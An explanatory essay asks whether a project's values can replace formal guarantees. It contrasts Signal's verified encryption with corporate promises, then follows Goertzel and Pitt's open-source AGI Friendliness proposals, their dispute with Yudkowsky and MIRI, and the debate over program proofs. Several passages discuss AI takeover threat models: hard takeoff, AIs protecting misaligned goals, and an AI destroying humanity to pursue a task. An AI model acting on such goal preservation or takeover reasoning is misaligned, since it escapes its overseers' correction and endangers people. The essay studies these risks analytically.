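# Can a project's values stand in for formal guarantees about how its system behaves?

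## What would it mean for culture to replace a guarantee?

People who build complex technology can give others two broad kinds of reason to rely on it. One is the project's culture, meaning the values, norms and habits, written or unwritten, that the people working on it share. The other is a formal guarantee, a mathematically proved statement that the system has a specified property under specified assumptions. Software companies, volunteers who maintain parts of the internet, operators of hazardous plants and developers of artificial intelligence have all relied on culture. Formal guarantees are much rarer and mostly cover small, critical pieces of software and hardware, though some researchers want to extend them to advanced AI. People disagree about whether culture can ever replace such a guarantee.

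A proof needs something to be a proof of, and that is the specification: the precise statement of what a system must or must not do. "The service respects its users' privacy" is too loose to serve, because two reasonable people could watch the same program run and disagree about whether it complied. "Nobody without the keys on the sender's or recipient's device can recover the text of a message" is much closer, once someone has defined "keys" and "recover". Formal verification is the work of proving, usually with a machine-checked proof, that a program or design meets its specification. The result has this shape:

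*For every run of the system, if assumptions A hold, then property P holds.*

A formal guarantee is valuable because it covers every run of a system, which no amount of observation can do. But it can fail in practice if its assumptions don't hold, even when the proof contains no mistake, and the property it guarantees, P, includes only what somebody thought to write down. How much certainty proofs about software provide is also disputed. There is no equivalent guarantee for culture, because a claim about culture is about people, and a user has to infer from it what the system will do.

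### Two messaging services

Suppose someone is choosing between two messaging services. The first stores messages on its servers in readable form, and its staff promise not to read them. The second uses end-to-end encryption, which means the sender's phone scrambles each message so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, and the staff cannot read the text they hold.

Real companies offer both cultural and formal assurances. Google's January 2024 code of conduct requires employees to access users' personal information only as company policy and data protection law authorise, and an employee who breaks the code can lose their job. The best-documented case of a formal guarantee is Signal, whose encryption protocol other large messaging products have also adopted. Two phones using it keep replacing their keys during a conversation. Each replacement is one-way, so a thief who copies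 today's keys cannot work back to last month's messages, and each mixes in fresh secrets, so the thief soon loses access to new messages as well. *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (Connell and Schmidt, 2025) describes how Signal added another layer of key replacement meant to withstand quantum computers. The team implemented around a dozen candidate designs and modelled them in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks and can prove that the model admits none. After choosing a design with a machine-checked proof, the team also proved properties of the code itself. Every time a developer submits a change, software translates the code into a language built for proofs and checks it again, and the build fails if any proof fails. The proofs of correctness cover what Connell and Schmidt call "core parts" of the implementation, not the whole app.

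Neither user escapes trusting people. They trust different people, for different things.

| The user relies on | Where staff promise not to read | Where encryption prevents reading |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who run the servers | Everyone with access keeps the promise, now and under any later management | Very little: they hold only scrambled text |
| Staff who write the app | They build sound access controls and do not copy messages elsewhere | They do not ship an update that copies messages before encryption |
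| The software | Access controls work and keep intruders out | The app on the phone matches the design in the proof, and the unproved parts do no harm |
| The devices | Nobody has taken over either phone | Nobody has taken over either phone, though key replacement limits what stolen keys can unlock |
| The other user | They do not pass messages on | They do not pass messages on, they run compatible software, and each user has checked the other's identity key |
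| Courts and governments | Nobody compels the company to use its access | Nobody compels the company to alter the app |

Encryption makes the most difference in the top row. With it, who can read a message depends hardly at all on the people who run the servers, whatever their character. The columns differ less in the lower rows. The entry about identity keys is easy to miss but important. Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026) note in *Automated formal analysis of Signal’s Double Ratchet* that the protocol assumes users have authenticated each other's identity keys by some outside route, such as comparing codes in person. If a user skips that step, they may be talking privately to an impostor even though the protocol's proofs still hold.

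### "Don't be evil" and "can't be evil"

Google's slogan "Don't be evil" dates from around 2000. In the 2004 *Founders' IPO Letter*, Larry Page and Sergey Brin told investors that the thinking behind it was "an important aspect of our culture". They also acknowledged that some people worried about Gmail's targeted advertising. They responded that they believed Gmail protected users' privacy, but gave readers no way to check.

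The founders also backed the slogan with a formal voting structure. They gave their own class of shares ten votes each, which left executives and directors with 61.4% of the voting power, and argued that this would help Google meet its responsibility to the world. The structure protects Google's leaders from outside shareholders who don't share their values, but it doesn't protect Gmail users if those leaders change their minds.

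"Can't be evil" came later, as a play on Google's phrase. Austin Hill, announcing the first funding round of the Bitcoin company Blockstream, recalled that he and his co-founder Adam Back wrote it on a whiteboard at the start of 2014, before anything else. They wanted financial systems whose users need "neither trust nor depend on someone's goodwill". Ali (2017), in *Can't Be Evil*, contrasted the two slogans. The hosting company Cloudflare had just dropped a neo-Nazi website after years of staying neutral about content, and another host, DreamHost, was fighting a demand from the US Department of Justice for the addresses of visitors to an anti-Trump site. Ali objected that a company had the power to choose at all, and that a host can be forced to use its power against its own wishes. He declined to argue about whether Cloudflare had chosen well.

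Ali had a commercial interest in the argument, having co-founded a company that built decentralised alternatives, but the DreamHost case supports his narrow point. DreamHost was evidently acting on its values, since it was in a legal fight over the demand, but the visitors' privacy still depended on the outcome. If DreamHost had never held their addresses, it would have had none to hand over.

The newer slogan is also an overstatement, because someone still has to decide what the code makes impossible and keep it that way. In a post presenting the company as a champion of Bitcoin's core values, Blockstream traced its origins to the values shared by the cypherpunks, a community of activists who promote cryptography as a defence of privacy. Although Blockstream was founded to make goodwill unnecessary, it was reasonable for it to ask readers to take an interest in its founders' beliefs, because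 much of the right-hand column above still depends on whoever writes the software.

### What lies between a promise and a proof

Most assurance in practice falls between a bare promise and a formal proof. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists the usual methods, which extend easily to the messaging service that relies on a promise.

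Performance testing measures a system against requirements fixed in advance. The company might hire people to attempt a thousand unauthorised reads and count how many succeed. If none do, the company knows that those thousand attempts failed and can extrapolate to similar ones. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its internal policies or the law, so an auditor might search the access logs for unauthorised reads. Certification adds an independent body that attests to the result. These methods all provide information, whereas enforceable rules impose penalties. An employee who reads a customer's messages may be dismissed, and a regulator may penalise the company. A developer's public promise that no court or regulator can enforce is usually called a voluntary commitment, and it is closer to culture than to a formal guarantee.

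An audit's value depends heavily on the criteria the auditor uses. DSIT's list of possible criteria includes regulation, standards, ethical guidelines and "organisational values", so a company could in principle pass an audit against its own ideals. Computer Weekly reported a warning from the German Marshall Fund, a think-tank, that much current auditing in the technology industry gives false assurance because companies assess themselves or outsiders assess them by the companies' own goals.

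DSIT includes formal verification in the same list, as one of eight techniques. That is fair for a catalogue, but the techniques differ in kind. When a service promises not to read messages, tests, audits and penalties make its staff less likely to read them, or more likely to be caught, but the staff still can. Encryption removes that ability, provided its assumptions hold.

Google's code of conduct combines an appeal to values with security procedures that restrict access, a helpline for reporting misconduct, a ban on retaliation and the threat of dismissal. So when somebody says that a company relies on its culture, some of the good conduct they credit to culture may be due to access controls and enforcement.

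### Three claims inside one word

"Culture can substitute for a guarantee" may mean any of three things, and people slide between them.

The most ambitious reading is that culture gives equal confidence, so that a user of the service that relies on a promise has as much reason as a user of the encrypted one to believe that nobody at the company is reading her messages. This is hard to defend for messaging, because a clean public record is weak evidence when a breach would leave no public trace. But confidence in the encrypted service was never total either. Cheval and colleagues found three weaknesses in the property that protects past messages if keys are later stolen. Several earlier analyses of the protocol had missed them, partly because those analyses simplified it, for example by ignoring messages that arrive out of order. One weakness was in the written specification, so a programmer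 who followed it exactly could have built something insecure. The other two were in Signal's main implementation. Signal's developers have since fixed all three. In *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH*, Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues (2023) also found problems in the step that starts a conversation, and they worked with Signal to improve it. The difference between the services is that outsiders can find a flaw in the encrypted one, say exactly where it is, and prove that the repaired version lacks it, which nobody can do with a promise.

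Culture and a formal guarantee cover different failures, so culture cannot replace a guarantee in the sense of preventing the same ones. End-to-end encryption protects message text from a curious employee, a burglar in the data centre and a new owner with different ideas, while a promise binds only those who made it and still feel bound. But a specification about message text covers nothing else. The encrypted service could keep records of who talks to whom and sell them, or add a feature that scans messages on the phone before encryption, and the theorem would still hold. A staff that cared about privacy would object to both. Culture can reach cases that nobody foresaw, which no specification can do. Google's code of conduct concedes that it is "impossible to spell out every possible ethical scenario" and relies on employees' judgement for the rest.

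On the modest reading, culture is the best option where no guarantee is possible. Most defenders of culture claim this, including Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who argue for building advanced AI within an open community. They concede that a proof would be better but say there isn't one. That is true of some services. A mail provider that chooses advertisements based on the content of messages has to process that content, so encryption that prevented this would end the service in its existing form.

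In that example, Google could have offered a mail service without targeted advertisements, so the guarantee was unavailable only under its business model. Sometimes a guarantee is unavailable because nobody has yet managed to produce it. According to Cheval and colleagues, comprehensive proofs of Signal's protocol were beyond automated tools until recent improvements to ProVerif, and their own proofs still took specialists several person-months. A claim that no guarantee is available therefore needs a date and a reason. Even when the claim holds, it leaves open whether the best available option is good enough to go ahead with, since someone may accept that culture is all there is and still conclude that the system should be delayed.

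### When the answer changes

How much a missing guarantee matters depends first on the stakes. Cultures improve by learning from failures. For example, if an employee of a messaging service reads a customer's messages, the company may dismiss him and use the case to train new recruits. This is a tolerable way for the company to learn, although it harms the customer. It isn't tolerable when a single failure could be catastrophic or irreversible, because the lesson would come too late. The case for insisting on guarantees in advanced AI rests largely on this difference.

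It also matters whether anyone can see a breach. Cloudflare's decision was public within hours, and people could argue about it and take their business elsewhere, so the company had a reason beyond conscience to be careful. If an employee quietly reads a stored message, the sender sees no sign of it. Good design can make a hidden breach visible. In Signal's newer protocol, the phones send key material in small pieces, and any large enough set of pieces will do. An attacker in the middle who wants to block new keys would therefore have to drop every message after a certain point, which Connell and Schmidt say users would certainly notice. A promise has no comparable mechanism unless the company builds one, such as access logs that someone outside the company inspects.

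A promise is also less likely to hold when more parties have to keep it. Suppose twenty separate companies run servers for one messaging network, and each has an independent 95% chance of keeping its promise for a decade. The probability that all twenty keep it is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. These figures are only an illustration, and real companies influence one another for better and worse. A shared culture has to hold everywhere a breach could happen, including among people who join later or who fork the code (copy it and develop it separately). Encryption is far less sensitive to how many companies run the servers because it relies so little on any of them, but it does depend on the apps on users' phones. When one user's app does not yet support Signal's new layer, the conversation goes ahead without it, and Signal plans to make the layer compulsory only once every app can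 use it.

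## Why have some AI builders relied on community values instead of proof?

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) present a project's culture only as a fallback for proof. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can think and learn across as many fields as a person can, and perhaps far better. They were building OpenCog, an open-source AGI framework whose code anyone could read, change or fork. They hoped such work would lead to Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that acts for human benefit. They did not believe anyone could guarantee this, though they "would love to be proven wrong", so they aimed for systems "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly".

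### Former colleagues

Goertzel and Yudkowsky have disagreed about this since 2000, when Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's company Webmind to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think harder about making it safe. Goertzel recalls in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025) that Yudkowsky also showed him a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) carried an endorsement from Goertzel, who called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years".

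Its publisher was the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2008 the institute and another of Goertzel's companies, Novamente, gave OpenCog its seed money, and Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute. He described this history in a 2010 blog post, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also published. The relationship weakened after the institute changed its leader and decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. By 2012, according to Goertzel and Pitt, the institute preferred closed development and was pursuing provably Friendly designs. When Goertzel wrote online about his latest AGI work, some of the institute's followers commented that they hoped OpenCog would fail because, they said, an AGI without a proof of Friendliness would kill everyone.

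### Three obstacles to a proof

Goertzel and Pitt saw trouble with every part of a formal guarantee for an AGI: the proof, the property P and the assumptions A.

A proof of safety would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. Goertzel sketched a design called GOLEM for an AI that might keep its original goals however often it rewrote its own code. He thought the design might lead to provable safety, but it would need far more computing power than anyone could supply. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable.

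Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, titled a 2006 blog post "Unprovability of Friendly AI", which Goertzel and Pitt cite. His technical paper from the same year, *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006), shows where such a limit could come from. It proves that powerful algorithms for predicting sequences have to be complex, and that beyond a moderate level of complexity their analysis is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. An AGI might therefore be Friendly even though no proof of it exists.

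It may still be possible to prove how some capable AGIs will behave, because designers can choose systems that suit their proof methods, as Signal's engineers did. But Legg's result is a reason to fear that designs simple enough to analyse will not be intelligent enough to be useful.

The property to be proved would be Friendliness itself, and moral philosophers have long struggled to state human morality precisely. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, noted that the institute's early guidelines had relied on words such as "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. Yudkowsky's later proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, looks for the values that people would share if they were at their best. Goertzel and Pitt imagine a man called Bob Jones who often longs to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be non-violent. Yudkowsky's method would discard the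 longing because it conflicts with Bob's better aspirations. Goertzel's method, which seeks a compact and consistent set of values close to those people already hold, would discard it because it is rare. If most people shared both Bob's longing and his aspirations, the two methods might give different answers, and a proof that an AI satisfied one definition would not show that it satisfied the other.

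A proof about behaviour in the physical world also needs assumptions about that world, which is enormously complex and which physicists can't yet fully explain. Goertzel added in 2010 that the next revision of physics might make a proof irrelevant. That objection is too broad, since engineers build bridges and verify software without a final theory of physics. People are harder to account for, because whether an action helps or harms someone depends on how people live and react, which nobody has formally described.

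Goertzel now also thinks the main difficulty is formalising the human world. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), a debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, he said that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, had become pretty good at working with theorem provers, and that his own AGI designs already had concise formal descriptions. He complained that nobody was properly funding even much easier projects, such as formalising all known mathematics. By his account, then, the missing mathematics matters less than it did in 2012, and the description of the world, which proponents of guaranteed safe AI call a world model, is missing partly because few people have funded the work.

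### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt made nine proposals. Four are mainly about how the system is designed and taught, and five are about the community around it and the pace of the work.

| Concern | Proposal | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Build in a capacity for several kinds of ethical knowledge | The AI draws on similar past cases, empathy, reasoning and habit together |
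| Design | Teach ethics in stages | Teachers reward, reproach and explain, and cover sharing before abstract justice |
| Design | Give it stable goals in a hierarchy | A few top goals generate the rest and govern much of what the AI does |
| Design | Create a society of AGIs with similar ethics | If one goes astray, the others correct it |
| Community and pace | Keep early self-improvement slow | The AI consults people and other AIs as it rewrites itself |
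| Community and pace | Connect it closely to the internet and its users | Many people train the AI and contribute their values |
| Community and pace | Encourage deep discussion between people who disagree | They arrive at shared values that can guide the AI's goals |
| Community and pace | Advance AGI and its ethics together | Researchers revise their theories after each gain in intelligence |
| Community and pace | Start sooner | Slower computers leave more time to learn |

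In Goertzel and Pitt's plan, people with opposed views would first work through possible futures together, as opponents did in the talks that helped South Africa end apartheid peacefully. Goertzel and Pitt hoped this would produce a blend of values in which every side could recognise enough of its own outlook. Online tools would then extend the process to far more people, and the result would shape the AI's top goals. They preferred this to Yudkowsky's plan because people rather than a program would work out what humanity values.

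The last stage is the least secure. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that an AI with explicit goals may not pursue them, because other processes inside it may intervene. They also had not yet tried the plan. OpenCog's agents in virtual worlds sought energy, certainty and company, but the team had not chosen these drives to promote Friendliness. Slow self-improvement also depends on the design, because an AI will consult people about changing itself only if it has a strong built-in motivation to do so.

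In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, one reader called the advice to start sooner shaky and pointed out that it suited Goertzel's interests. Starting early does leave more time for ethical theory to keep up, but it also gives later developers, including careless ones, something to build on, especially when the code is open.

Goertzel and Pitt knew that a malicious group might fork an open project. They preferred openness anyway because outsiders can find flaws in public code, and because they distrusted any elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone. Secrecy offers limited protection, since a member can defect or someone can seize the project by force. They called these reasons qualitative and said that nobody could rigorously weigh openness against secrecy.

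They were just as frank about the proposals, none of which gives a guarantee. The society of AGIs would fail in a "hard takeoff", the case that most worries their critics, where one AI improves itself so fast that it outgrows all the others. If its ethics changed at the same time, the others could not stop it, although an AI in a society of similar AIs might find it hard to get that far ahead.

Goertzel and Pitt also say that nobody can estimate how much the proposals would help. They hope the proposals would make a good outcome "more likely than not," but they have not shown this, because someone who knows neither the original odds nor the size of the improvement can't tell whether the final odds are above one half.

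### Why good intentions may not be enough

Yudkowsky worries that builders may have good values and still fail to get them into the machine. In 2001 he summed up Friendliness as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but added that he meant this summary for other humans, not for a young AI. People fill in what such a phrase leaves out. In one of his thought experiments, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and the AI converts the solar system into computer hardware, killing everyone. Listeners know at once that this is wrong because they apply a great deal of unstated judgement, which the AI has only if somebody manages to build it in. A very intelligent AI might work out what its makers meant, but it would act on that knowledge only if it already had the goal of doing what they meant.

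An AI with the wrong goal may also keep it. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) discusses a vastly intelligent machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule into Mickey Mouse. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, thought the machine was unlikely to change that goal, based on researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs would tend to protect the goals they have. Goertzel called the goal stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Because pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, he suspected that other processes would partly drive any real system, and that it would drift away from a goal like this one. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this and said that the institute had none for its view. Drift is also little reassurance, because it could carry an AI away from Friendly goals too.

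Yudkowsky wrote that a failure of Friendliness could have "arbitrarily large" consequences. He thought AIs might quickly pass the human level, so he ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI staying stupid or misinformed. This makes a proof attractive, because builders can finish it before they switch the system on. But the LessWrong post *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* warns that a proof of Friendliness might simply be wrong. MIRI's later research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, has separate sections on error-tolerant designs and on specifying values, so MIRI's researchers were not relying on a single theorem.

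### The missing argument

In a 2010 post, Goertzel called the institute's position the "Scary Idea", the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He couldn't find a clear written argument for it, so he assembled one. The first premise is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. The second is that human values are fragile, so a rough copy of them may not be good enough. The third is that a hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and that the result will probably not respect people's right to exist unless the AI starts from a provably Friendly design. Goertzel found the first premise plausible and doubted the others.

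He had heard that claim from Anna Salamon of the institute, in a 2010 guest lecture to his course at Rutgers University. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He and others wanted to build one with Friendly-looking goals, raise it with care and bring it into human society. In his telling, Salamon then retreated to the weaker position that some risk remained and, with such high stakes, it was "better safe than sorry". When he complained about this in the 2012 dialogue, Muehlhauser agreed that the Scary Idea was common at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied Muehlhauser. Within weeks someone posted a draft attempt, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, and described its reasoning as still informal.

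Goertzel is right that nobody builds a mind at random, but his reply doesn't settle how precise builders have to be. He thinks human values are robust because they have changed through history and take many forms today, but all of that variety is among humans. Goertzel and Pitt themselves trace human empathy to things like an infant's physical contact with its parents and people's ability to synchronise their breathing, neither of which an AI has.

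Salamon's second argument also deserves more respect than Goertzel gave it. It applies whenever the chance of disaster is large enough to matter, even if disaster is unlikely. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he would stop if someone gave him a rational argument that his work would "most probably" be destructive to humanity, which, taken literally, means that a 40% chance would not stop him.

### How much time would there be?

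In 2010 Goertzel proposed learning by experiment. Researchers would build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and game characters, study how they behaved, and develop a theory of AI ethics from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause or build an "AGI Nanny" to hold back dangerous technologies. Engineers usually learn this way, but it takes time and requires the early mistakes to be small.

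The case for relying on community values may depend on whether and when a hard takeoff happens. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* suggests that Yudkowsky's insistence on mathematics would make sense if a hard takeoff were overwhelmingly likely soon after the first AGI. The person who shared Goertzel and Pitt's paper on LessWrong thought their approach might work if there were no hard takeoff, or at least not an immediate one.

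Goertzel's forecast has moved towards a fast takeoff, the condition that favours his critics. In 2010 he said he could not estimate the odds of a hard takeoff and expected gradual progress until one became possible. In 2026 he told Shapira that he expected human-level AGI around 2029 and a massive increase in capability six to twelve months later, or sooner. If he is right, most of the learning has to happen before human-level AGI arrives.

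Goertzel's team is trying to do some of it with OmegaClaw, an experimental AI agent that can rewrite its own code while someone chats with it. It sometimes misunderstands what people want, and it has occasionally disabled itself with a bad rewrite. Those rewrites did no harm beyond that, and the team responded by having the agent test changes on a copy of itself first. When Goertzel spoke to Shapira, the team had not yet finished adding the goal system meant to make the agent beneficial.

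He also described some mathematical progress. He believes that an already compassionate superintelligence with the right design would probably stay compassionate as it rewrote itself, because it could simulate the effects of each change first. He has not managed to prove the same of a system at roughly human level, which is less able to model itself, but he says the danger is greatest between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence.

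### Is decentralised development "technically safer"?

Goertzel wrote his 2025 essay in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He concedes that nobody can rule out human extinction and accuses them of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A commenter on the essay objected that the book's claim is about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques.

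Goertzel argues in his essay that transparent, decentralised development is "technically safer". He says an AGI is less likely to end up with a narrow and destructive goal when thousands or millions of people contribute to it and govern it. He compares this to open-source software, which he says is often safer than closed software. In 2012 he and Pitt had called their preference for openness intuitive. He is more confident in the essay but offers no new measurements.

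He has tried to apply the idea through SingularityNET, which since 2017 has been building a network on which AI could run without a central owner. SingularityNET now belongs to the ASI Alliance, whose crypto-token had a market value of $541 million when Shapira interviewed him, so his projects have a financial stake in decentralisation.

The argument is stronger when many people shape the goals of a single AI, since any of them could block a destructive goal, than when each person runs their own AI and can give it such a goal alone. Shapira asked how a world of separate, superhumanly powerful AIs would stay in balance. Goertzel expects them to share thoughts directly and form a "mindplex", a group more unified than a society but less unified than a single mind, because cooperation solves more problems than conflict does. He accepted, however, that a mindplex could be malevolent, and said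 he had not convinced himself that an AGI that started out nasty would become kind. His optimism therefore depends on the values that builders put in at the start, which decentralisation alone cannot supply.

For the dangerous period before superintelligence, he asks whether people should fear many groups with human-level AGI more than they fear Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin each controlling one. The comparison is a serious reason to prefer decentralisation, but it doesn't make either situation safe.

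Goertzel compared building AI to raising children and said that his three grown-up children are nice people. Shapira replied that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion is built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion is built in, and said that AI builders would have to design an equivalent. Good parenting would help only after they had done so.

### Is "more likely than not" good enough?

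A better-than-even chance of success can be enough for many decisions. An investor whose projects each have a 60% chance of success can do well, because the successes pay for the failures. But if a single failure would kill everyone, the same odds mean a 40% chance that everyone dies.

Waiting is not automatically right, though, because it has risks of its own. Suppose that building now would turn out well with probability *p*, and that waiting for better assurance would raise this to *q*. Let *s* be the probability that nothing ruins the opportunity in the meantime, such as a nuclear war or a more reckless developer. If all that matters is whether things turn out well in the end, waiting is better whenever

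*s* × *q* > *p*.

If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.9, waiting is better as long as *s* is above two-thirds, so even a 30% risk of disaster in the meantime would not justify going ahead. If *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.97, *s* must be at least about 0.98. Knowing that *p* is above 0.5 is therefore not enough to decide, because the choice depends on how much safer the AI could become and how dangerous the delay would be.

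Goertzel thinks the delay would be very dangerous. He expects people to invent more destructive weapons even without AGI, and he and Pitt argued in 2012 that governments would not manage to ban AGI. They saw no clear line between AGI and useful everyday AI, and they thought countries that refused to join a ban would be hard to catch because AI research leaves no physical traces as a nuclear test does. But when Shapira asked him for the probability of doom, Goertzel joked that it was π percent and said that nobody had a rational way to estimate it. Shapira pointed out that an 80% chance of catastrophe without AI could justify a gamble that a 10% chance would not.

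In 2010, Goertzel also wrote that people who hold back beneficial AGI because of speculative concerns are "killing my grandma", since AGI could cure diseases and extend life. Suppose one person in a hundred dies each year and AGI would save them all. Then 1% of the people alive would die during a year's delay, and the delay would be worth it for those now alive if it cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. This calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for waiting, and other dangers during that year, which would weaken it.

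The standard also becomes riskier as more groups follow it. If five groups each built an AGI with an independent 60% chance of being Friendly, the chance that all five were Friendly would be about 8%. The risk would be smaller if the Friendly AGIs could restrain the others. Goertzel and Pitt hoped they could, but could not promise it in a hard takeoff.

Shapira asked whether Goertzel would speed up or slow down every AI researcher if he could. Goertzel said he would speed them up, because he expected to reach AGI before the big technology companies and the Chinese government anyway. Any confident developer could give that reason, and at most one of them can be right. Those who would rather wait have no reliable figures either, but they can usually reverse that choice later, whereas nobody can undo an extinction. They lose that advantage if a less careful developer builds AGI first, so Goertzel's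 case depends heavily on his belief that nobody can stop the others.

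## Are proofs about software more than agreement among experts?

Goertzel and the Singularity Institute disagreed about whether anyone could prove an AI safe, but both thought a proof would be worth having. Long before, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had questioned the worth of proofs about even ordinary programs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they argued that a proof convinces mathematicians only after their community has read it, reworked it and used it, and that no community would ever do this for a proof about a program. On their account, a proof gets its authority from a community's culture, so it can't be an alternative to culture.

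### How a theorem earns belief

Published proofs are often wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. De Millo and colleagues also describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that supported the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

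A proof can be wrong for years without anyone noticing, so proofs alone can't explain why mathematics is so reliable. De Millo and colleagues thought the explanation was the scrutiny and use a proof gets after it is written. A mathematician explains it to a colleague at a blackboard and drops it if the colleague is unconvinced. Otherwise, she circulates a draft and then submits it to referees. Readers restate the result in their own terms, find other proofs of it, generalise it and use it in proofs of their own. Engineers use it to design bridges, and the bridges stand. Any of these steps could expose an error, so a theorem that has been through all of them deserves a good deal of trust.

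Few theorems get that far, because mathematicians ignore most of what their colleagues publish. Stanislaw Ulam estimated that they were publishing about 200,000 theorems a year. The results that get attention are simple to state and pleasant to think about.

In principle, every correct theorem has a formal derivation in which each step follows from the axioms by a fixed rule. Hardly anyone writes these derivations out. Bertrand Russell helped show that it was possible, but *Principia Mathematica* took three volumes to cover elementary arithmetic.

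### Who would read a verification?

Formal verification does write out the derivation. De Millo and colleagues pictured a programmer who gives an automatic verifier a 300-line program and gets back a 20,000-line proof. Its steps would be trivial and contain no idea that anyone could use elsewhere. Nobody would explain it at a blackboard, and a programmer who ran into the hall to announce it would become "a social pariah", so people could accept it only on faith.

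*Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Lamport, Maurer and other readers, 1979) replied six months later in the same journal, *Communications of the ACM*. W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, had done something very like running into the hall. A colleague could not work out why a short program for sorting 100 numbers always finished. The program compares neighbouring numbers. If they are in the wrong order, it swaps them and steps back one place; otherwise, it steps forward. Because its position *I* moves in both directions, it isn't obvious that it ever reaches the end. Maurer saw the answer while driving home and turned round to deliver it.

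His idea was to count *U*, the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order, and to track the quantity

2*U* − *I* + 99.

When the program steps forward without a swap, *U* stays the same and *I* rises by one, so the quantity falls by one. When it swaps and steps back, *U* and *I* each fall by one, so the quantity again falls by one. When it swaps at the very start of the list, it then steps forward, and the quantity falls by three. The quantity can't be negative while the loop is running, since *I* is at most 99 there. A whole number can't keep falling forever without going below zero, so the program must finish, whatever list it is given. A list of 100 numbers has at most 4,950 pairs in the wrong order, so the quantity starts no higher than 9,998 and the loop runs fewer than 10,000 times.

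De Millo and colleagues replied that Maurer had supported their argument. They said he could enjoy the problem because it was a short, clean algorithm, and they had never denied that people read proofs about algorithms. They doubted that he would lie awake thinking about a report-generating program in a company's accounting package.

They were probably right that verifications are dull, but their argument also depends on a verification being worthless unless people read it, and the replies to that claim are much stronger. Maurer pointed out that nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces from a programmer's text either. Programmers had once done that translation by hand, and had objected when machines took it over. He hoped people would come to trust verifiers as they had come to trust compilers. He also estimated that a computer doing a million instructions a second could check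 all 1,907 pages of *Principia* in under two hours.

Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, wrote in his *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that he didn't believe in deciding whether a theorem was correct "by a general election", since it either follows from the axioms or doesn't. He explained in a later note that the letter was really about the Association for Computing Machinery's rules for submitting programs for publication, which had appeared in the same issue as the 1979 paper by De Millo and colleagues. The rules covered indentation and comments but did not require any reason to think the program worked. Lamport wanted authors to supply the ordinary human kind of argument that mathematicians give one another. He thought De Millo and colleagues had made some excellent observations but had set up a false choice between sensible engineers who ignored verification altogether and naive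 enthusiasts who expected perfection from it.

### Certifying and explaining

Thirty years later, *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) cited several large theorems that mathematicians had checked by machine, in formal texts of 30,000 to 75,000 lines. One was the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had wrongly claimed to have proved. These texts are much shorter than De Millo and colleagues had feared, partly because a formal proof can use any theorem that someone has already checked instead of starting from the axioms every time.

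Some proofs had also become too large for the social process to check. Thomas Hales used extensive computation to prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Referees for a leading journal worked on the proof for three years and concluded that they believed it but could not check it completely. Hales then started a project to verify it formally. The classification of finite simple groups fills more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors. It isn't clear who has read the whole proof, which is a problem for the view that a theorem becomes trustworthy when a community reads its proof.

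Asperti and colleagues borrow the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea that a proof has traditionally both certified that a statement is true and explained why. A computer can take over the certifying and leave people to look for explanations. They agree with De Millo and colleagues that mathematics and programming are social activities, and they want verification to support collaboration. A program that checks half-finished work as people write it, and immediately shows what a small change has broken, would be more useful to a team than one that checks only the finished work.

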